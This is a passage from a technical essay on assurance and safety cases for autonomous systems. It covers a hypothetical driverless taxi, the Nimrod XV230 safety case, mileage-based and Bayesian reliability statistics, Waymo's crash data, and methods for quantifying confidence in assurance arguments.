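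One way to achieve this is to limit what the detector can do. The company could let it trigger braking but never cancel braking triggered by another sensor, and could limit the taxi to 20 km/h beside parked lorries. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but less than 3 metres from 20 km/h. An engineer can use such figures to calculate how late a detection can safely come, without knowing how the detector works internally. The disadvantage is that the taxi is slower and sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

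Developers can also guard a learned component with a simpler one. Hawkins and his co-authors recommend a hardware backup where it is impractical to show that software has the necessary properties. For the taxi, this could be a radar unit with one written rule, to brake if anything solid is within stopping distance. Engineers can understand this rule completely, but the guard also has to perceive the street. If it cannot distinguish a child from an empty cardboard box, the taxi will keep stopping for rubbish, and the developers needed machine learning to make such distinctions. The guard will also add little if the radar misreads the polished lorry too.

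A third option is for the software to maintain an explicit model of the taxi's surroundings. The software uses the model to predict what the sensors should register next, and the car slows down when the readings don't match the prediction. Engineers can inspect the model and check the driving rules against it. If the model represents the space behind the lorry as hidden and possibly occupied, the taxi will slow down there before it has detected anyone. Kinds of object or behaviour that the model leaves out may still cause problems.

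A good record is a weaker guide to untested conditions, where engineers would most like to rely on understanding. Someone might reject the requirement because doctors reasonably prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, but a drug's record has the same limitation as a detector's. The three safeguards are worth having because they let the company base more of its argument on parts of the taxi it understands. Wherever a pedestrian's safety still depends on the detector alone, the company has to rely on the detector's record.

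### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of the 29 people they invited from their professional networks to find out which methods engineers use in practice to assess their arguments. All 19 had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems, and they had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on such arguments in the car industry, six in defence and four in aviation, with some overlap. Two analysts independently labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic and then discussed their differences. They agreed on 57% of the detailed labels before the discussions and 97% afterwards.

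All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a method for calculating confidence to a real system, and thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number".

Several participants had been impressed by defeaters. One participant's organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product without noticing anything seriously wrong. When it began raising doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems, roughly a dozen of them hard to fix. But participants said they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters, and that engineers can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which may inflate confidence. Another participant thought engineers trust peer review more than they should.

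Thirteen participants named extra work as an obstacle to assessing confidence, and twelve named inadequate guidance. Seven mentioned safety culture, including the possibility of unwelcome results. Fourteen had used assessment results to communicate with managers and other interested people, but only six described using them to help decide whether to deploy a system. Many of these engineers therefore seem to assess confidence more to explain and improve a safety case than to decide on a release.

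Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and may be unrepresentative, and that they left out engineers who assure risky systems without writing assurance cases. Seventeen participants said assessing confidence had benefited their projects, but these are their own impressions. The study did not test whether the methods the engineers favour distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

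### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The crew could not have controlled the fire because it started in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and Safety Cases*).

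The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

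According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". An argument that an aircraft is safe because engineers have dealt with each of its hazards cannot succeed when so many remain open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave also found that the company had deliberately not told its customer the scale of the hazards, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. In a 2009 statement, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

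Competent analysts could have found the danger of fuel near a hot pipe by examining the aircraft, whereas even a careful taxi company may miss a dangerous combination. Haddon-Cave concluded, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

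We therefore learn more from the Nimrod case about how people prepare safety cases than about the form of the argument. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) identifies three weaknesses of current practice: confirmation bias, assurance after the fact, and treating the safety case as paperwork. Hawkins expects a better process to help more than new notations would. The Nimrod safety case had all three weaknesses. The team was writing about an aircraft that had been in service for decades, and Haddon-Cave found that the task had essentially become box-ticking.

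He traced this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about the fire risk. Bloomfield and Rushby advise asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and an aircraft with a dangerous but rarely triggered fault could easily fly for decades without a catastrophe. There had also been earlier incidents and warning signs, according to Risktec, and each gave the team a specific reason to doubt that the aircraft was safe.

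## What testing and operation can establish

Statisticians can calculate how probable a long accident-free record would be if the true failure rate were unacceptably high. If that probability is very low, the record is good evidence that the rate is lower. A developer can use the same calculation to work out how far its cars must drive without an accident to support a given claim.

### Driving without a failure

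Suppose the taxi company wants to show that its cars have fewer than one injury collision every 3.85 million kilometres. Assume for now that the collision rate is constant and that what happens in one kilometre doesn't affect any other. If the rate is *r* injury collisions per kilometre, the probability of driving *d* kilometres without one is e^(−rd). A fleet exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of driving 3.85 million kilometres without an injury collision, and a 14% chance of driving twice as far without one.

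The company needs a distance at which such luck would be improbable. For a confidence level C, it sets the probability equal to 1 − C and solves for the distance:

distance = −ln(1 − C) / rate

For 95% confidence, the cars must drive about 3 / rate, or 11.5 million kilometres, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For 99% confidence, they must drive about 4.6 / rate, or 17.7 million kilometres.

These distances assume that the fleet has no collisions. If the company permits one, the distance required for 95% confidence rises to 4.7 / rate (18.3 million kilometres), and if it permits two, to 6.3 / rate (24.2 million). It should choose one of these rules before it starts. If it kept driving until the results satisfied any of them, a fleet that missed the target would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

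As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% here is confidence in the classical sense, which means that if the rate were worse than the target, the chance of seeing no failures over that distance would be at most 5%. It is not the probability that the cars meet the target.

The test counts every collision, whatever its cause, so it covers hazards that nobody has listed, provided that the test conditions resemble those in service. But it may not reveal what those hazards are. On the figures assumed earlier, the taxis hit someone behind a reflective lorry at dusk once every 20 million kilometres. There is a 56% chance that 11.5 million kilometres of testing would include no such collision, so the company could meet its overall target without discovering this hazard.

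### Rates too low to test

By this formula, very strict targets require an impractical amount of testing. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, it needs about three billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take a thousand copies running day and night more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, pointed out this problem in 1993. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports a main conclusion of this early work: some systems must be so reliable that failure-free operation alone could never feasibly give enough confidence in them. This conclusion is about testing as the only evidence, and leaves open how much other evidence might add.

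A related calculation shows how little a failure-free record establishes without other evidence. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the classical formula to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that such cars do no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need twelve and a half years. If some deaths do occur, showing that the fatality rate is 20% below the human one takes far more driving, about 5 billion miles by RAND's method.

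RAND assumed a constant failure rate, which in practice requires the car and its driving conditions to stay the same. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for twelve years, so the figure of 275 million miles understates the difficulty of demonstrating safety.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before it goes on the road, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the failure rate is below the target, which is what most people take "95% confidence" to mean.

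Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution. When the data contain few failures or none, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that somebody may have chosen for mathematical convenience. Zhao and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial prior belief. The method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the lowest final confidence.

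Suppose the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the rate is at most a tenth of the target, T. For a record with no failures, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly T/10, the highest rate that her belief allows. It puts the remaining 10% only just above T, because testing would rule out much higher rates more easily. She therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the fleet meets its target. Over a distance *d*, a clean record has a probability of e^(−0.1Td) at the lower rate and e^(−Td) at the higher one. Dividing the first by the second gives e^(0.9Td), so her odds become 9 × e^(0.9Td) to 1. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which she reaches when

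distance = ln(19/9) / (0.9 × T) ≈ 0.83 / T

For the taxis this is 3.2 million kilometres instead of 11.5 million. The table shows how the distance changes with her initial confidence.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most T/10 | Failure-free distance for 95% confidence | For the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 / T | 22.0 million km |
| 50% | 3.3 / T | 12.6 million km |
| 75% | 2.1 / T | 7.9 million km |
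| 90% | 0.83 / T | 3.2 million km |
| 95% | none | none |

This result depends mostly on the prior. Someone who is 90% sure that the rate is at most T/10 is already at least 90% sure that it is below T, so the driving only has to raise her confidence from 90% to 95%. If she starts at 50%, she needs more driving than the classical formula requires.

Zhao and colleagues give a similar example for deaths. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, she needs 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. If she is only 10% sure at the start, she needs 476 million. No amount of fatality-free driving would justify a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because her initial belief gives no grounds for that claim.

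A failure greatly increases the distance this method requires. For a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raises it to 3.9 billion miles, compared with the classical figure of 243 million. This is because the worst prior changes after a death and now puts the assessor's 90% at the lowest physically possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues take to be one death in 10^15 miles. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is safe.

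### Where the 90% would come from

The method is only as reliable as the assessor's initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that she might base this belief on simulations, or on verification of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without using machine learning. She could start with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults, and lower it to allow for doubts about those records.

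For driverless cars, it is hard to estimate what fraction of comparable fleets met their targets, because there are few such fleets and fewer still have enough mileage to show whether they did. A simple radar guard would be easier to verify, except for the possibility that the radar misreads the polished lorry. Zhao and colleagues accept that it "requires investigation" how anyone could support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from driverless cars.

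Tests of individual components are another possible basis for confidence. Herd and Burton, in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, warn that single scores such as accuracy measure safety risk only partially and indirectly. Suppose the taxi company's detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. With so many tests, the 95% interval extends less than a tenth of a percentage point either side of the score, so chance variation does not put the result in doubt.

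But some of the labels may be wrong, and nobody has checked that the test images represent the places where the detector will work. The two researchers use *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. If the company assigns 2% to uncertainty because of the labels and images, and divides the other 98% in line with the test results, its opinion that the detector will handle a given scene correctly is 97.5% belief and 0.5% disbelief. Counting half of the uncertainty in the detector's favour gives an estimate of 98.5%, but counting none of it gives a lower bound of 97.5%, which is below the 98% target. The company can therefore no longer conclude from the tests that the detector meets the target, although it may well do so.

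This apparently small change triples the estimated failure rate, from 0.5% to 1.5%. If bad labels meant that 600 of the 39,800 passes were really failures, the true score would be lower still, at 98%. Running another 40,000 tests on images from the same source would not help much, since it would reduce only the chance variation, which was already negligible. The company would learn more by having people recheck a random sample of the labels and by comparing the images with new recordings from the streets.

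### What driverless taxis have shown

By the end of June 2026, ten years after RAND's study, Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost reaching RAND's figure. Waymo compared its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the areas where it operates. It found that its cars were involved in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The counts include crashes that were the other party's fault.

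The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where the human rate would predict 58. Even with so few crashes, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the true reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Missing police reports may matter more than chance. Waymo takes severity from these reports and classes a crash as "unknown" in this category if it has not obtained the report in time, so a few late reports could double the count.

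The evidence is much weaker for some cities than for others. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. The table applies the formula e^(−rd) to Waymo's mileage and rounded human crash rates to show how likely a fleet no safer than human drivers would be to have no serious crashes.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of having none |
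|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

In Atlanta, then, a fleet with the human crash rate could quite easily have produced the same result.

The data do not yet support a separate claim about deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have about three fatalities in 271.3 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would have a 5.2% chance of having none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and any death would lower that confidence. It would take about 550 million miles without a death to show that the cars have half the human rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo's service, because it includes motorways and country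 roads, whereas Waymo compares itself with human drivers on city surface streets.

The large fall in serious injuries should make us more optimistic about deaths, but we would still need to count deaths to know whether they have fallen too. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries is reasonable if driverless cars have about the same ratio of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers. That ratio may differ, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that compares federal crash reports for driverless and human-driven cars, Jang (2026) found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones.

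Other comparisons also favour Waymo's cars over human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles. Jang notes that it found the biggest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Jang also cites a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Insurance claims provide a further check, since they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer than for people driving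 the latest cars.

Injuries fell partly because driverless cars often have no one inside to be hurt. Jang found that about half were empty when they crashed, whereas a human-driven car always has someone in it. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars cannot explain the fall in injuries to people outside the car. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark.

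The human drivers with whom Waymo's cars are compared include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it is hard to calculate a crash rate for attentive, unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The new United Nations rules use a competent and careful driver as their benchmark, so the fleet data do not directly show that Waymo's cars would meet that standard.

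The crash data show even less about other companies. Operators record driverless operation differently in the federal files, and under the stricter of Jang's two definitions, 455 of the 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 involved Waymo. A new company that cited Waymo's record as evidence that its own cars are safe would have to show that its software and streets are similar to Waymo's in the ways that affect safety.

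### When earlier miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. A software update, a new city or clustered failures can undermine this assumption.

Zhao and colleagues extended their method to the first two problems. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, all 69 million miles count as evidence there too. If she is 99% sure, the company must drive about 19 million more miles in the second city without a death. If she is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million. The same figures apply when the company replaces the software and the assessor is 99% or 80% sure that the new version is no worse.

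The second city needs 170 million miles, compared with 69 million for the first, because the assessor had strong initial grounds for thinking the car safe in the first city but has only a moderately confident comparison for the second. The worst prior also includes the possibility that the car is excellent in the first city and unacceptable in the second. More clean miles in the first city do not rule this out, and beyond a certain point they make it relatively more probable.

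A bad update can also go unnoticed in a fleet average. Suppose one version of Waymo's software drove 5 million miles with the human rate of serious crashes before the company withdrew it. That version would add about one crash to the existing three, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to 93%. The miles driven by the latest version matter most for a decision about it, but there may be very few of them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, therefore give developers a separate template for arguing that a system remains safe as it adapts and changes.

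Clustered failures are harder to detect from test data. All the taxis run the same software, so a condition that causes one to fail will probably cause others to fail too. If the company tests through a mild winter and it then snows, hundreds of cars may fail on the same evening. The failure-free formula treats 11.5 million kilometres as 11.5 million independent trials, but if most were driven on the same dry roads, they are equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

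*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the case of an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent. It finds that failures can allow her confidence in the car's safety to eventually approach certainty. A likely reason is that an unbroken run of successes could mean either that the car is safe or that the tests keep repeating one easy case. A failure followed by a long run of successes is evidence against the second explanation.

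### Monitoring after release

Because of these problems, a company has to keep checking its claim once the cars are in service. Burton and Herd say the assurance argument itself should include a claim, supported by evidence, that developers can detect and deal with problems that emerge in operation. One such problem is *distributional shift*, a change in the mix of scenes that the system encounters, such as the arrival of electric scooters. Software can flag inputs that look unlike its training data, but Burton and Herd point out that it is difficult to measure how well this works, because such inputs are rare and hard to define.

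They also expect procedures for recording data, for restricting or halting the service, and for updating the software safely. An update that improves one property must not make another unacceptably worse. If the taxi company retrains its detector on pictures of reflective lorries, it has to check that the new version still recognises children on bicycles.

Near misses can provide evidence sooner than collisions. On the figures assumed earlier, the taxis fail to register a person behind a reflective lorry once every 10 million kilometres and hit one once every 20 million. Over 11.5 million kilometres, there is a 68% chance of at least one such failure and a 44% chance of a collision. But the company benefits only if it notices the failure. A car that has not registered a pedestrian will not log a near miss with her, so the failure will be missed unless another sensor detects her or somebody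 reviews the recording.

During supervised testing, companies also count *disengagements*, when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues think a falling rate helps in planning tests but is unreliable evidence that the car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car detects a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more or pay less attention, so the rate can fall partly because they miss dangers. A downward trend over ten software updates also does not guarantee that the eleventh will be an improvement.

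Waymo's published results show how a safety estimate changes as a fleet drives more miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports an 85% reduction in serious injuries at about 56 million miles. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious or fatal injury crashes at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million, shortly before the current figure of 95%. Each total includes the earlier miles, so the four results are not independent, but their consistency makes it less likely that the early results were luck.

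A collision can reduce confidence much faster than collision-free driving builds it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the taxi company considers only two collision rates possible, T and T/10, and is 95% confident in the lower one. A collision is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so a single collision reduces the odds in favour of the lower rate from 19:1 to 1.9:1, and confidence drops to 66%. To get back to 95%, the fleet would have to drive almost 10 million more kilometres without a collision.

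The company also learns from the collision at dusk that reflective lorries are dangerous, which a count leaves out. It can stage crossings behind such lorries, measure how often the detector fails, and retrain it. But because the retrained detector is a new version, the miles driven before retraining may be weaker evidence of its safety.

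## Putting a number on confidence in an argument

Mileage can support a claim about how often the taxis collide, but it is much weaker evidence for other claims in the safety case, such as that the engineers listed every relevant driving condition. Some researchers propose giving each part of an assurance argument a probability and combining these into one figure for the top claim. Others doubt that anyone should base a release decision on that figure.

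### Two kinds of probability

A probability can be part of a safety claim, as in "the taxis have fewer than one injury collision every 3.85 million kilometres". It can also describe how strongly someone believes a claim, as when an engineer is 95% confident that the rate is that low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the first kind *internal* and the second *external*.

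Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare external confidence to a weather forecaster's track record. If her forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, she can forecast sun for tomorrow and add that she is 95% confident. They also point out that developers can gain confidence by making a weaker claim. Nobody should be confident that the taxis will never injure anyone, but the company might justify high confidence in a less ambitious claim.

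Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that combines the two kinds of probability. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, then

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose the company is 95% confident in its argument, and the collision rate would be ten times the claimed limit if the argument were wrong. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 times the limit. If the rate would instead be a hundred times the limit, the expected rate is almost six times the limit, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

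### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

To calculate external confidence, assessors first estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and then work up to the top claim. If the parent claim must be true whenever all its subclaims are, and the subclaims are independent, the *product rule* applies:

confidence in parent ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Here c₁ is confidence in the first subclaim, and so on. The subclaims are often not independent, because one bad assumption can make several of them false. The *sum-of-doubts rule* avoids this problem. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, and

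doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

with a maximum of 100%. The rule allows for the worst case, in which no two subclaims are ever false together and each therefore adds its full doubt.

Suppose the taxi company is 95% confident in each of its three subclaims (about the requirements, the detector and the planning software) and 90% confident in the sideclaim that these cover every way of failing. The product rule gives 77% confidence in the top claim, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 75%.

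Overall confidence is much lower in longer arguments. Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of a safety case about whether an AI system might assist cyberattacks. It had only seven components, but 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each. Under the product rule, this figure is the seventh root of 0.95. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, it comes from dividing 5% of doubt equally among the seven components, which leaves about 0.7% for each. They expect such confidence to be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. With a hundred components at 99% each, the product rule gives 37% overall and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero.

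### Simulated experts

The initial estimates can come from the *Delphi method*, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues tried this with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, instead of human experts. They assigned each instance one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers had varied less between rounds.

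The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting community. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, although the forecasters could use more recent news. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The researchers then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning the cyberattack safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of proving justified, and the estimates varied little when the researchers repeated the process.

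This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, far weaker than agreement among fifty independent experts would be, because all fifty instances of the model share the same training. Good calibration also doesn't show that the panel can tell which events are more likely. If 40% of the events in a test happen, a panel that answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated. The Metaculus questions were also about world events in general, so performance on them is a poor guide to how well the panel judges a specialised safety claim.

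### The NASA study

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines twelve methods. Five use *Bayesian networks*, diagrams that specify how the probability of each uncertain statement depends on others. Six use *Dempster–Shafer theory* or related approaches, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted when there is little evidence. The last uses a weighted average.

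Researchers had tested only two of the twelve methods on people. In one test, 31 Master's students assessed short arguments on a verbal scale. The method's results typically differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, about as much as students who repeated an assessment differed from their first answers. But the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, so the test could not show that the method would work on new arguments. In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method and completed a survey. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but their opinions do not show that it would.

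For most of the other methods, the published support was an example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed the inputs. They kept the original rules and weights as far as possible, which made it harder to argue that they had misused the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third had only an unsuitable one, so these three did not pass either.

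One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method that Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee proposed in 2013. Imagine a system with 21 hazards. For each of the first twenty, engineers offer a mathematical proof that they have eliminated it. For the last, they offer a fault analysis and test results to show that it is rare enough. The assessor gives each proof a "sufficiency" of 0.80, and the method's rule for combining evidence gives the last hazard 0.815. With equal weights, the overall sufficiency is

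(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the twentieth proof, so the proof does not show what it should. The assessor notices and reduces its sufficiency to 0.05. The overall figure becomes

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

The method's inventors rejected an argument when its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only about 0.10, so the argument still passes, even though the engineers have almost no evidence that they have dealt with one of the hazards. Graydon and Holloway found that in six of the twelve methods, good evidence can hide missing or contrary evidence in this way.

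Multiplication can cause the opposite problem. In another of their examples, an assessor has at least high confidence that engineers have controlled each of twenty hazards, and is very confident or certain about seventeen of them. The method they were testing still gives "very low" confidence that the system is safe.

In a third example, Graydon and Holloway took a Bayesian-network method and lowered the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If the taxi company in the collision at dusk had used this method, it could have had almost no confidence that its hazard list was complete and still reported high confidence that its cars were safe.

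They conclude that, without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to release a critical system. They do not blame probability theory itself. They also complain that few proposals explain how to use the result. If a method gives 80%, a manager does not know whether that is enough for release.

### Different rules for different arguments

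Bloomfield and Rushby had themselves proposed using the product and sum-of-doubts rules, but no longer recommend them for general use. The results become very low in large arguments, and they largely ignore how the subclaims support the parent. The new method distinguishes four cases:

- **Diverse** subclaims support the parent in different ways, so each may cover what another misses. Assessors multiply the doubts.
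- **Partitioned** subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. Assessors take an average, weighted by how much of the total concern or risk belongs to each part.
- With **contained** subclaims, one rules out every concern that the others rule out. Assessors use the highest confidence.
- **Cumulative** subclaims build on each other, and the parent needs all of them. Assessors multiply the confidences, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier subclaims are true.

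In every case, they then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. The table applies these rules and the two older ones to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, before any adjustment for the sideclaim.

| Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Product | 61% |
| Cumulative, if the second and third figures rise to 89% and 95% given the earlier subclaims | 76% |
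| Partitioned, with equal weights | 85% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can therefore matter much more than a few percentage points in an estimate. An assessor who mistakes contained subclaims for diverse ones will report a doubt of 0.3% instead of 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a diverse argument concerns *unreachable code*, such as old debugging instructions that should never run. Such code is hazardous because a fault might activate it. Suppose testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. If static analysis finds only problems that testing would also find, it adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%.

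The sideclaim is that the methods are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence in it, the result is 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing gave alone, and favourable results from static analysis should not make the engineers less confident. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the methods overlap but testing is still right, so the published figure is a safe lower bound but a misleading estimate. If confidence is 99.5% when the methods are independent and 95% when they overlap completely, the average is 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99%.

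The new method can still produce low numbers. The taxi's three main subclaims are cumulative, because the car needs correct requirements, a detector that meets them and planning software that responds, so the company would still have to multiply its confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude the same about one step in the cyberattack safety case, where the developer must detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. Multiplying confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in these stages gives 22%.

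### How well the reply answers NASA's objections

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is that assessors should calculate confidence only after reviewers have resolved serious doubts and judged the argument logically sound. In the example with 21 hazards, reviewers would reject the claim that rests on the faulty proof, and nobody would calculate an average until the engineers had corrected the proof.

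This relies on the reviewers to prevent the absurd result. It also works less well in milder cases, because reviewers must either accept or reject a subclaim, while confidence comes in degrees. Suppose they accept twenty subclaims, each that engineers have eliminated a different hazard. They have 95% confidence in nineteen and 70% in the other, so an equally weighted average is almost 94%. Yet the probability that the engineers have eliminated all twenty hazards cannot exceed 70%, because that is the probability that they have eliminated one of them. The average would suit a different claim, such as that the system will cope with whichever hazard it meets next.

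Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice and investigate a weak subclaim as they work through the argument. That is reasonable if the assessors look at the separate figures, but a manager who receives only the final 94% cannot tell that a subclaim is weak.

The reply works better for incomplete hazard lists. If the assessor has 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and 0.1% confidence that the list is complete, multiplying the two gives 0.09%, which is far more plausible than 86.4%. With 99.9% confidence that the list is complete, the result is 89.9%.

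Graydon and Holloway also object that some results depend on how engineers divide the hazards. The average of two subclaims at 95% and 50% is 72.5%. If the engineers split the first into ten subclaims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and expect confidence in each subclaim to change when engineers divide the evidence. Their own weighted formula is a better answer, because if the first subclaim accounts for half the risk, its ten parts should share that half, and the result stays at 72.5%. The engineers then have to justify the weights, which may be difficult for hazards they have rarely or never observed.

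### Uses of the number

This kind of calculation can help engineers find the weakest part of an argument. Suppose the taxi company has 98% confidence in its requirements, 90% in the detector, 98% in the planning software and 80% in the completeness of its list of conditions. The product is 69%. Halving the doubt about the detector raises it to 73%, while halving the doubt about the list raises it to 78%. The company should probably look for missing conditions before it buys more tests of the same kind. Small errors in the estimates would not change this conclusion, but an engineer who was wrongly 99% sure that the list was complete would reach the opposite one.

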